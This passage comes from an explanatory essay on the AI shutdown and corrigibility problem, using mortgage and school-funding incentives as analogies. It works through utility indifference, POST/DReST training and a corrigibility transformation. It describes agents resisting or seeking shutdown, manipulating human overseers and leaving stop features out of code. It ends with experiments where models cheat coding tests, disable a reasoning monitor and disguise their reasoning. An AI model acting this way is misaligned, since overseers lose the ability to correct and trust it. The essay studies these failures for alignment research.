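Those figures explain only part of the gap. If half of the nine points came from borrowers who had been up to date, and these borrowers held two thirds of the loans, nearly 7% of them defaulted because of the settlement. That is about four times the 1.6 points from the other study. The rest presumably comes from differences in the loans and the statistical methods. The researchers also disagree about who responded most. Li and Zhao find the problem worse among riskier loans. The draft by Mayer and colleagues is closer to that finding than it looks, because borrowers with the most mortgage debt relative to the value of their homes had the largest rise in percentage points.

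An agent rewarded for accepting correction could behave like the borrowers who avoid catching up. If it already has a fault, and repairing that fault would end the help or cancel the reward, it would do better to leave the fault in place. Someone looking only for sabotage would miss this, because the agent has done nothing to create a new fault.

Closer checks than Countrywide's crude test did not prevent borrowers from falling behind in order to qualify. The federal government launched the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) in 2009 with several additional eligibility requirements and a trial period before any permanent change to a loan. Mayer and colleagues describe this as a slower approach that reduces deliberate default but may reach some families too late. In *Strategic Default, Loan Modification and Foreclosure*, Klopack and Pierri (2017) used a sharp cut-off in HAMP's eligibility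 rules to study its effect, and found that it raised delinquency among eligible borrowers by 13%.

The response, however, came mainly from borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. Borrowers with equity in their homes would have put it at risk by defaulting. Among Countrywide's borrowers, even those with equity responded, by about half a percentage point a month, perhaps because they faced fewer questions.

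HAMP also reduced foreclosures among borrowers who were already behind, as the government intended, and a programme can be worth having even if some people fail in order to join it. Mayer and colleagues do not claim that the Countrywide settlement did more harm than good. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system if the failures that qualified it for correction were as minor as a missed payment. Goldstein and Robinson relied on similar reasoning when they accepted that a shutdown-seeking AI might misbehave to get itself switched off. This reasoning is much weaker if the agent can get correction only by doing serious damage.

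### Disability labels in Texas and debts in Sweden

A school district that receives extra money for each disabled pupil has a reason to classify more pupils as disabled. The University of Michigan's *Many schools designate students as disabled to garner aid* summarises a study of this by the economist Julie Cullen, which covered more than 1,000 Texas districts from 1991–92 to 1996–97. When the extra revenue for a pupil in special education rose by 10%, the share of pupils classified as disabled rose by 1.4%, so a district with 1,000 such pupils would end up with 1,014.

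The response to each change in funding was small, but the revenue kept growing, by 9% a year on average. At Cullen's rate, this would have raised the share of disabled pupils by about 1.3% a year. The actual increase was 3.6% a year, so money accounts for a little over a third of it, in line with the 35% that Cullen reports.

Schools can respond in this way because it is often unclear whether a pupil has a disability. The American Economic Association, in an interview with the economist Briana Ballis about a later Texas policy, notes that the decision is often subjective and left to teachers, diagnosticians and parents. For the same reason, we cannot conclude from Cullen's figures that the new labels were wrong. Some of the extra pupils may have needed help all along, and the money may have led schools to look for them.

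In 2005, Texas gave its districts the opposite incentive. It set a target of 8.5% for the share of pupils in special education, and districts above it faced sanctions if they did not reduce their share. Districts still decided which pupils counted as disabled, so they could now gain by refusing the label to a pupil who needed it. This resembles the agent that prevents a press when the reward for accepting one is too low.

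Swedish local governments provide a case of failing through neglect. When central government is known to rescue towns in trouble, each town has less reason to watch its spending. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The government would like to promise in advance to give no more, but once a town is in trouble it gives more anyway. This is Buchanan's dilemma with a town as the recipient. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, used data on 1,408 discretionary payments from the Swedish government to local governments between 1979 and 1992. On average, a local government's debt rose by more than 20% when it went from a hard budget constraint, where it could expect no rescue, to a soft one.

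The estimate does not separate towns that ran up debts to obtain a rescue from towns that just worried less about debt. The distinction may not mean much for a town, because a council can approve one popular project after another without deciding to need help. Developers face a similar difficulty with an AI system that becomes less careful because somebody always fixes its mistakes. They may find no single action that looks like an attempt to get corrected, even though the expectation of help has made correction more frequent.

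Sweden has also attached conditions to its help. *Assist or desist?* examines a programme that required 36 municipalities in financial trouble to cut their costs and balance their budgets before they received a grant. A municipality that spent freely in the hope of a rescue would later have to make cuts, so it had less to gain from running up debt.

### How large the response is, and what carries over to AI

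These studies measured different things, so one cannot rank the programmes by how badly they went. But together with the thresholds derived earlier, the studies suggest that people's response depends mainly on what they must give up to fail, how much help they would get, and how well they know the rule.

Missing two mortgage payments damages a homeowner's credit record, and the homeowner can lose the house if the help does not arrive. Classifying one more pupil as disabled has much milder consequences for a school. In the formulas of Soares and colleagues, such consequences are the cost of manipulation, and the range of safe rewards shrinks as that cost falls. Many AI systems could fail with very little consequence. A coding agent can break a test by changing one character and then restore it. Developers can add a penalty for failure, much as insurers charge more after a claim, but they have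 to do so deliberately, whereas a homeowner faces consequences without anyone arranging them.

The size of the help is the factor that applies most directly to AI systems, because developers set the reward for accepting correction. Cullen's study gives the best evidence on size, since it tracks what happened as the extra money per pupil changed. The Swedish figures also show that expecting help can change behaviour before any money arrives. Homeowners kept their houses and enjoyed the lower payments, whereas an agent that shuts down does nothing afterwards. The mortgage studies therefore apply better to corrections that leave a system running, such as retraining or more computing power, than to a payoff for shutting down.

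Borrowers had to learn about the sixty-day rule before they could act on it. Searches for "Countrywide Modification" jumped in October 2008, when newspapers reported the settlement, and borrowers explained the rule to each other online. The government could have limited the damage with a look-back date, which restricts help to people who were behind before the announcement. An AI system in training does not have to read about the rule. If it fails by accident and scores higher, training makes that failure more likely, whether or not the system understands why. Hudson's agent learned to loop back over the trigger tile although nobody could have told it to. A system in training can also face such a choice thousands of times, whereas a homeowner might face it once or twice in a lifetime.

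People also hold back for reasons other than payoffs. Mayer and colleagues mention moral considerations and people's limited ability to work out what would benefit them. Habit probably plays a part too, since someone who has paid on the first of the month for years may never consider stopping. These restraints would help explain why so few borrowers responded to the Countrywide settlement. It raised defaults by 0.54 percentage points a month, so about 16 in every 1,000 borrowers defaulted because of it over three months, although some stood to save thousands of dollars a year. Many others would have received less, or could not be sure of receiving anything, so conscience and ignorance do not fully explain the low response.

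The agent in the formulas has none of these restraints. A language model may have learned something like them from human writing, or from training that rewards honesty, but further training that rewards failure would work against them. Ignorance offers even less protection, because a more capable model is more likely to work out how its developers decide when to correct it.

The averages in these studies also conceal large differences between people. A 10% rise in defaults came from a small number of borrowers who stopped paying, while the large majority did not change their behaviour. Copies of one AI model differ much less. If the incentive leads one copy to fail in a given situation, most of the others will probably fail too, so the response could be close to zero in one version of a model and close to universal in the next.

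## Making the agent indifferent, or giving it no preference

Countrywide offered the same terms to every borrower in a group, so some of them stood to gain by missing payments. To avoid this, it would have had to match each family's help to exactly what that family lost by defaulting, and revise the amount whenever the family's circumstances changed. No lender can do that, but the designers of an AI system might be able to, because they can write the adjustment into the agent's utility function. Utility indifference adjusts the agent's payoff so that its expected payoff is the same whether or not anybody presses the button. A newer proposal is to train the agent to have no preference about when it shuts down, instead of balancing its payoffs.

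### The correcting term

Soares and colleagues analyse a version of utility indifference that goes back to Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors. It combines the normal goal, $U_N$, with a second function, $U_S$, that ranks shutting down above doing anything else. The agent's full utility is

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

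and the correcting term is

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The expected value of $U_N$ acts as a bonus that gives the agent everything it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it has nothing to gain by preventing a press. The agent also has no reason to cause a press, because the expected value of $U_S$ acts as a penalty that takes away whatever it would have gained from shutting down.

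Suppose the agent expects 100 from carrying on, and $U_S$ gives 10 for shutting down and 0 for resisting. The correcting term is then 100 − 10 = 90, so after a press the agent gets 100 for shutting down and 90 for resisting. If it wins the lottery and now expects 1,000 from carrying on, the term rises to 990, and the agent gets 1,000 for shutting down and 990 for resisting. It still complies, because the term adds the same amount to both options.

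Now write $v$ for what the agent expects from its normal goal if it takes a certain first action and nobody presses the button. The correcting term makes the agent expect $v$ after a press too, so the action is worth

$$E[U; a_1] = p(\text{no press})\,v + p(\text{press})\,v = v$$

With the correcting term, the chance of a press no longer matters to the agent. In the earlier worked example, manipulation lowered the value of the agent's normal goal by 2, so preventing or causing a press is now worth 98, while leaving the button alone is worth 100. Leaving it alone would still be better if manipulation lowered that value by only 0.001. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will not give up any value in terms of its normal goal, however small, merely to change the chance of a press.

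### How exact the balance must be

Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows what happens when designers choose the payoff in advance instead of having the agent compute it. The simulated agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. The public slowly turns against petrol cars and, at the end of the sixth step, presses a button that makes every further petrol car worth −2. The agent can also lobby during a step, building nine petrol cars instead of ten to move the press 0.6 steps earlier or later.

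Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 or less, and for an earlier press when it was 2.5 or more. Of the values tested, only 2.0 stopped the lobbying, because it made an electric car after the press worth as much as a petrol car before it.

As before, the two rewards need not match exactly, because manipulation means giving up some reward. For each step of lobbying, the agent gives up a petrol car, worth 2, and moves the press by the time it takes to build six cars. Ignoring discounting and rounding, lobbying is worthwhile once the two rewards differ by more than 2/6, so the safe range runs from about 1.67 to 2.33. A more persuasive agent needs a more exact balance. If one step of lobbying moved the press by five steps, the range would shrink to between 1.96 and 2.04.

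Holtman then had the agent compute the correction itself when the button was pressed. At five levels of lobbying power, from 0.2 to 5 steps, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones without lobbying. An agent without the correction lobbied at every level.

The correcting term works only as long as the agent keeps it. In another simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars to delete the term. The agent turned down four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. When a penalty of 10,000 was added for any change to the reward function, the agent held out for just over 5,000 cars. Holtman points out that such a large penalty would also let anyone extract cars from the agent by threatening to change its reward function.

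### Managing the news

Since the chance of a press no longer matters to the agent, it behaves before any press exactly as if it believed that nobody would press the button. Soares and colleagues show how this can go wrong when the agent builds something. They imagine an agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, where making the machines stop on command would take slightly more effort. Suppose that leaving this feature out raises the agent's utility by 1 under its normal goal, but lowers it by 1,000 under $U_S$ if someone presses the button and the machines keep running. The correcting term then rises by 1,001, which offsets the loss and adds 1. The agent therefore gains from leaving the feature out even if it is shut down, so it does.

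Holtman attributes this result partly to the model's assumption that nothing in the world can alter the agent's utility function. In the factory simulation, the reward function is part of the world. As long as the button can be pressed, the agent avoids changes to its reward function that would make it behave differently after a press.

Utility indifference can also bring back the incentive to cause a press. For example, an agent might get 10 under its normal goal if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent can first build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press is 10. The correcting term gives the agent the same amount after a press. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, even though the coin still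 lands tails half the time.

This does not contradict the earlier result about costs. The agent values each action by what it expects from its normal goal if the button isn't pressed, and the arm raises that value by ensuring that the button is pressed in the bad cases. The agent would build the arm even if doing so reduced the arm's value by 4, because the remaining 6 is more than the 5 from watching. For the same reason, an agent that found an arm set to press the button on heads would remove it.

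The incentive grows with the size of the gamble. Suppose the agent can either take a safe 100 or make a bet with a 1% chance of 1,000 and a 99% chance of nothing. The bet is normally worth 10, but if the agent arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed whenever it loses, the bet is worth 1,000 to it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

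An agent that cannot reach its shutdown button could commit in advance to acting destructively whenever something turns out worse than it hoped, so that people shut it down in exactly those cases. The picture-making agent, for example, could draw disturbing pictures after every disappointing batch. It would have an incentive to do this even though its developers had removed the bonus for stopping, and doing so would break the no-inducement condition.

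Soares and colleagues compare this to "managing the news", the philosopher David Lewis's phrase for a fault in evidential decision theory. That theory tells people to choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken. Someone who skips a blood test to avoid a bad result is managing the news, because the test has no effect on the illness, just as the arm has no effect on the coin.

Holtman's correction avoids the problem in the coin example because it depends on the situation when the button is pressed. Once the coin has landed tails, carrying on is worth nothing, so the agent gets no compensation for stopping.

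### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that the agent might do better to reason about what would happen if the button were in a given state, and left the details for later. Jessica Taylor worked out a proposal of this kind in 2016. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call it causal indifference and write it as an algorithm. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

$$E[U_N \mid do(\text{no press})] + E[U_S \mid do(\text{press})]$$

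The *do* means that the agent imagines something outside its control setting the button, rather than finding the button in a certain state. If the agent has built the arm and finds the button unpressed, it can infer that the coin landed heads. But if an outside force holds the button up whatever the arm does, the agent learns nothing about the coin, and heads and tails remain equally likely. The arm is then worth 5, the same as watching, so if building it loses any value, watching is better.

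Causal indifference also fixes the failure in the construction site example. The agent has to do well in a world where the shutdown command arrives, and it gets no compensation for doing badly there. If its machinery ignores the command, it loses the full 1,000, so it makes the extra effort to ensure the machinery obeys. Soares and colleagues had expected this failure to be harder to fix than managing the news.

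The agent still has no reason to make sure that people know when to request shutdown. Carey and Everitt call a human vigilant if they request shutdown whenever their information suggests that shutdown would be better. Causal indifference removes one motive for misleading people, since the agent doesn't care whether the request comes, but the agent may have others.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which the human is equally likely to want the system on or off. The human always makes the right request unless the system manipulates them, in which case they may fail to request shutdown when they want it. The system scores slightly higher on its normal goal if it manipulates the human, for reasons unconnected with shutdown. Under both utility indifference and causal indifference, the system manipulates the human and then obeys whatever request it receives. The human's expected utility is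 −0.25, compared with 0 if the system had shut down.

This is the problem from Carey's earlier work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent gained at least as much from tampering as it lost. The gain can be very small. In Holtman's factory example, the agent would press or disable the button for a 1% rise in a single step's output.

Carey and Everitt also suggest requiring the right behaviour directly. The agent would pursue its goal subject to three constraints: it shuts down when asked, keeps the human vigilant, and makes sure that shutting it down does no harm. The last constraint stops the agent from making itself indispensable. But vigilance and harm both depend on what the human really values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that if designers could specify those values, they could build an agent to maximise them and would have much less need for a shutdown button.

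Their constraints do not fully rule out inducement either. A vigilant human may request shutdown more often than necessary, so an agent that prompted needless but harmless shutdowns could meet all three constraints, though one that did serious damage to get itself switched off would not.

### Thornley's theorems

So far, every design has assumed an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how far the difficulty extends beyond such agents. The agent in his model can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Preventing lowers the chance of a press and causing raises it, and neither has any other effect. Thornley's First Theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

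- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it will do at the next step and takes that into account now.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
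- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers the outcome in which somebody presses the button. The theorem applies equally to resisting and seeking shutdown, and it doesn't use utility numbers.

An agent could escape this result by having no preference. The Second Theorem shows how rarely that can happen if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects it either prefers one or is indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent runs for a short or a long time and discovers between zero and five facts. For any given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two, it must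 prefer a short run with four facts to the same long run. So for each long run, there is at most one short run that the agent finds equally good, which allows indifference in at most six pairs. In at least 30 pairs, the agent has a preference about when it shuts down.

The Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to prevent or cause its own shutdown. Most useful work requires patience, so designers can't count on the sacrifice involved to deter tampering. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the next step than 50 in this one. Thornley shows that it would also give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. An agent that preferred to be shut down would make similar sacrifices to cause a shutdown.

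An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions, so each condition suggests a possible solution. Utility indifference violates the condition that preferences do not depend on which other options are available, because the correcting term changes with the agent's prospects. Another approach is to train the agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that developers could be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods of tampering it encountered in training, and later build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to stop it when it has an unusually good opportunity.

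Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific dislike into the agent only if it would otherwise tend to ignore people's wishes, which Thornley has not shown. But willingness to obey a request does little to restrain an agent before anyone has made one.

### A lack of preference that survives a bonus

Thornley's preferred solution is to give up completeness, so that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference in how the agent responds when one option improves slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two identical ten-pound notes will choose the one that comes with an extra penny, but someone who cannot decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds a hundred pounds to the salary.

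If an agent is exactly indifferent about shutdown, a small bonus for continuing to run gives it a reason to prevent a press, and a small bonus for stopping gives it a reason to cause one. An agent with a preferential gap can receive either bonus and still have no preference. It also avoids the argument about the 36 pairs, because it can prefer five facts to four within each running time while having no preference between any short run and any long one.

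Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but none between any two of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines these preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

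They illustrate this with a small grid where the agent collects coins. The agent shuts down after two moves unless it steps on a button that gives it one more. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the extra move and a coin worth 4 with it. An agent with the intended preferences steps on the button half the time. It takes the coin worth 4 when it has the extra move and the coin worth 2 when it does not.

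It may seem odd to describe an agent as safe if it postpones its own shutdown half the time. The safety is supposed to come from a further property, which Thornley derives from POST together with other conditions. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares two options by working out how well each would go at every possible length, and adding up the results:

$$\text{choose } X \text{ over } Y \text{ if } \sum_{l} u(X \mid l) > \sum_{l} u(Y \mid l)$$

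Here $u(X \mid l)$ is the utility of option $X$ given that the agent runs for length $l$. The same lengths must be possible under both options. The formula does not include the probability of each length. Cullen and colleagues compare the agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do can change their chance of dying at any moment.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of an early shutdown. It scores 2 if it stops early and 10 if it runs on, so its average score is 6. Blocking the button would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10% but lower the score by 1 in either case. The average would rise to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2, so an ordinary maximiser would block the button. The POST agent compares the unweighted sums, 2 + 10 = 12 and 1 + 9 = 10, and leaves the button alone. It would also refuse to give up 1 point to make an early shutdown more likely, even if it scored more by stopping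 early. The rule therefore removes the incentive to prevent or cause a press, provided that interfering lowers the score however long the agent runs.

If interfering doesn't lower its score, the agent has no reason under the rule to refrain, and on the grid it interferes half the time. Giving up completeness protects against a bonus for one length over another, but the agent will still interfere if doing so improves its score at every length.

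### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward meant to produce these preferences, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same grid many times without being able to remember how long it ran before. In round $i$, it receives for a coin of value $c$

$$r = \lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

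where $m$ is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $a$ is how often it has already chosen this length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of running longer. On the grid above, taking the coin worth 2 in a short run and taking the coin worth 4 in a long one both give 1 in the first round, while taking the 2 in a long run gives only 0.5. The $\lambda$ factor discourages repeating the same run length. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, an agent that has made ten long runs would get 0.59 for the best long run in round eleven and 1.69 for the best short one. The agent cannot alternate on purpose because it does not remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then doing as well as it can within that length. Cullen and colleagues cite a proof that any policy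 that maximises this reward has both properties. The agent gets no reward for the shutdown itself, so it has no bonus to pursue by misbehaving.

To test whether the training carries over to new situations, Cullen and colleagues trained agents on 976 small grids and tested them on 200 others. They scored *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spread its choices across lengths, with an even split between two lengths scoring 1. They scored *usefulness* as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available at the length it chose. With two standard training algorithms, the agents scored about 0.75 on both measures. Their usefulness was 11% higher with one algorithm and 18% higher with the other than that of agents trained only to collect coins, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

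A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* (June 2026) reports tests on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers trained each on 2,048 written scenarios with four options: the best and worst ways to spend a short run, and the best and worst ways to spend a long one. They then tested the models on 500 scenarios of a new kind, in which a model could choose to make a longer run more likely. Doing so raised its average score but lowered its score at each length, so a model that maximised its average would do it and a neutral model would not.

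| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Scenarios where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training moved both models in the intended direction on a problem it had not covered, which is encouraging given how short it was. The safety of the result would depend on how the model picks its answers. If it always gives its most likely answer, it almost never gives anything up to press the button that delays shutdown. If it picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, a 30% chance of pressing the button each time leaves only about a 3% chance that it never does so on ten independent occasions.

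The researchers also ran control tests to see whether the models had just learned to avoid anything connected with shutdown. Qwen behaved roughly as the theory requires. It tended to influence shutdown when that improved its score at every length, was close to indifferent when doing so carried no penalty, and mildly avoided it when it carried one. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had learned a cruder rule than the intended one. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the scenarios stated that the model could influence a human overseer to get a longer run. Training cut the rate at which it did so from 91% to 47%.

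In the main test, the models could pay only to delay shutdown, so the scores do not measure whether a trained model would pay to bring it forward. The no-inducement condition concerns the latter. In theory, the training should work equally well in both directions.

### What neutrality costs and what it leaves open

Thorstad's main complaint about POST is that it lowers performance. On the grid with the two coins, an agent that always steps on the button collects 4, while a neutral agent collects 3 on average. If the distant coin were worth 400, the neutral agent would still go for it only half the time and average 201. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he has kept his money. The tax dodger forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail, and the neutral agent likewise ignores that it could collect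 more by extending its own run.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary sense of the word. They chose it because an agent that always took the longer run would have the preference they are trying to remove. A tax dodger who ignores his influence on the outcome makes a mistake, but developers may want an agent to ignore its influence on its own shutdown. The loss of usefulness is also narrower than the grid suggests, because a neutral agent can still work on long projects. It takes into account how things will go if it runs for a long time, but it won't give anything up to make a long run more likely. That could still be a nuisance in practice, because a neutral robot has no reason to interrupt its work to recharge if running out of power counts as a shutdown.

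Hudson also mentions the loss of performance, and objects on safety grounds that the agent ignores probabilities, so it treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose that after a command there is a 99.9% chance that the agent stops at once and a 0.1% chance that the signal fails. If it spends its last moments handing over its work properly, it scores 10 if it stops and 0 if it survives. If it spends them preparing to carry on, it scores 9 if it stops and 50 if it survives. The handover is better on average, by 9.99 to 9.04. But the agent adds the two scores without weighting them, so it compares 10 with 59 and prepares to carry on.

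Cullen and colleagues note that the agent does not have to treat all run lengths as equally likely. Designers could reduce the problem by giving less weight to long runs from the start. But the agent would remain neutral only if the weights stayed fixed, so they could not fall when a shutdown command made survival unlikely. Very low weights on long runs would also make the agent neglect long projects when nobody had asked it to stop.

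Another gap is that POST by itself guarantees nothing about the other agents a neutral agent might create, as Thornley concedes in a reply to a reader of the June version. The agent will create helpers if they improve its results enough at each length. He offers two reasons for optimism. The easiest helpers for an agent to make are exact copies of itself, which would also be neutral, whereas building a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require separate training. A neutral agent also would not use resources to hide its helpers in order to avoid shutdown, so people would probably notice them. This is better than the agent at the construction site, but it relies on people watching for helpers.

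The coin example is also a problem for POST. Suppose the agent earns 10 for heads only if it keeps running, and there is a 10% chance of a shutdown unrelated to the coin. If it just watches the toss, it expects 0 from a short run and 5 from a long one, for a total of 5. If it builds the arm that shuts it down on tails, a long run can happen only after heads, so it expects 0 from a short run and 10 from a long one. The total is now 10, so under the formula it should build the arm. The agent would build it to choose which situations end in shutdown, not to change how likely shutdown is. This raises the total because the formula calculates the expected reward for each length only from the situations in which that length occurs. Calculating it as if something outside the agent's control set the length would presumably remove this incentive, as it did for utility indifference.

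## Paying for willingness instead of for the event

The picture-making agent received its 12 only if somebody pressed the button. Its developers could instead reward its willingness to stop, by the same amount whether or not anyone asks. If a request to stop comes with probability $p$, a bonus of $b$ for accepting it adds $pb$ to the agent's expected reward, which the agent can raise by making requests more likely. A bonus of $b$ for willingness adds $b$ whatever $p$ is, so the agent can't raise it that way. Similarly, a plumber paid a monthly retainer instead of by the visit doesn't earn more if the pipes keep leaking.

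The plumber on the retainer might still leave the phone off the hook. Similarly, an agent that would lose by being corrected could declare itself willing, collect the bonus, and then block any request for correction. Paying for willingness instead of for each correction removes the agent's incentive to cause corrections, but the agent's normal goal still gives it an incentive to prevent them. The corrigibility transformation, which Hudson presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is meant to remove both incentives.

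### How the transformation works

The method changes an agent's normal goal in four steps. An update here means a shutdown or a change of goal.

1. The agent gains the ability to refuse any update sent through an official channel, at no cost. Each action it chooses includes a decision to accept or refuse updates that arrive in the meantime.
2. The reward for an action becomes the total score that the agent could expect under its normal goal if it took that action and refused updates. It gets this reward even if it accepts them.
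3. The agent cares only about the reward for its current choice, which it receives before carrying the action out.
4. The agent gets a small bonus, $\delta$, for choosing to accept.

Together these give

$$R(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, \text{refuse}) + \delta\, i$$

where $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $i$ is 1 if the agent chooses to accept updates and 0 if it refuses. $Q$ is the predicted total score.

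If an agent can refuse correction without using any resources, it has no reason to use them on cutting wires or misleading people. Refusal becomes its only worthwhile defence, and the bonus then makes refusal slightly worse than acceptance. The one-step horizon matters because an agent that cared about later rewards would want to stay in operation to collect them. Such a short horizon would normally make an agent useless for long projects, but here the predicted score already includes the long-term results.

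The tile world described earlier shows what each part contributes. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, and each crossing of the trigger tile has a 50% chance of producing a shutdown request. Disabling requests first and crossing the tile a second time each cause a delay that subtracts 1. The table compares four plans under the normal goal, a bonus of 12 for each accepted shutdown, a bonus of 2 for willingness with nothing else changed, and the full transformation with $\delta = 2$.

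| Plan | Normal goal | Bonus per shutdown | Bonus for willingness | Full transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | **10** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 11 | 7 | **12** |
| Disable requests first, then accept | 9 | 9 | **11** | 11 |
| Cross the tile twice, accept requests | 2.25 | **11.25** | 4.25 | 11 |

With a bonus for each shutdown, the agent crosses the tile twice to get a second chance of receiving a shutdown request. With a bonus for willingness alone, it disables requests and then agrees to accept them. A larger bonus doesn't help, because the agent would earn the same bonus by going straight and accepting. Under the full transformation, disabling requests and crossing twice each lose 1 and gain nothing, so the agent goes straight to the target and stops if asked.

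The transformation also removes the need to choose the bonus carefully. In this example, a reward per shutdown produces the intended behaviour only if it is between 10 and 11. The bonus for willingness could be 0.01 or 1,000, because every plan that accepts requests gets the full bonus.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would be the same in a world where official updates never took effect. The transformation makes any normal goal corrigible, as long as that goal doesn't value the agent's own goals for their own sake. The new agent also scores as well as the old one would have until the first request arrives, if the world responds only to the agent's actions and not to its goal. An extension penalises the agent for creating successors that are not corrigible, but it assumes that designers already know which actions would create them.

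The method protects less well against corrections that the agent would welcome. The basic version assumes that an update never raises the agent's expected score on its normal goal. That assumption is false for the agent whose developers respond to slow work by giving it more computing power. Here, Hudson suggests basing the reward on the predicted score from refusing or from accepting, whichever is higher. The agent stays as productive as before, but it also keeps any incentive it had to work slowly. If the upgrade raises its expected score from 100 to 130, slow work followed by the upgrade still earns nearly 130 under the new reward.

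### The experiments

Hudson trained small neural networks in a version of the tile world, with a reward of 32 for reaching the target and 64 training runs for each method. Some agents had ordinary training, some received an extra 2 or 128 for each accepted shutdown, some could not refuse shutdown, and some had the transformed goal with a bonus of 8. When only the official shutdown channel was active, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 92% of tests. That was about as often as possible, since crossing the tile triggered a request 90% of the time. The rate was 8% with ordinary training, 8% with the small extra reward and 9% with the large one. In 80% of tests, agents that could not refuse pressed the button that disabled shutdown requests.

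Crossing the tile repeatedly is the best plan for an agent that gets a reward of 128 per shutdown, but the trained agents did not learn it. When no request came, they went on to the target. The experiment therefore supports the transformation as a way to get acceptance, but it doesn't show that rewarding each shutdown leads trained agents to seek shutdown. All the agents had started by practising refusal, and those rewarded per shutdown had few chances to discover that acceptance earned more. A bonus for willingness arrives at every step, which probably makes it easier to learn from.

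In another experiment, agents earned a point for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent pick only ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed goal and a reward of 64 per update both led to accepted updates in more than 96% of tests. Where fruit was scarce, the rate was 95% with the transformed goal and 74% with the reward. According to the main text, the agents rewarded for updates often passed over a ripe fruit beside them to pursue a supervised one. According to the appendix, they did not show the best version of this strategy, which was to head for a supervised fruit as soon as possible. At most, this is evidence of a partial tendency to seek correction.

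The language-model test used 64 programming problems that only a cheating program could pass. Hudson told three models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. The models could switch the monitor off. The table gives averages across Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo.

| | No way to disable the monitor | Could disable it | Could disable it, transformed goal |
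|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests by cheating | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | – | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

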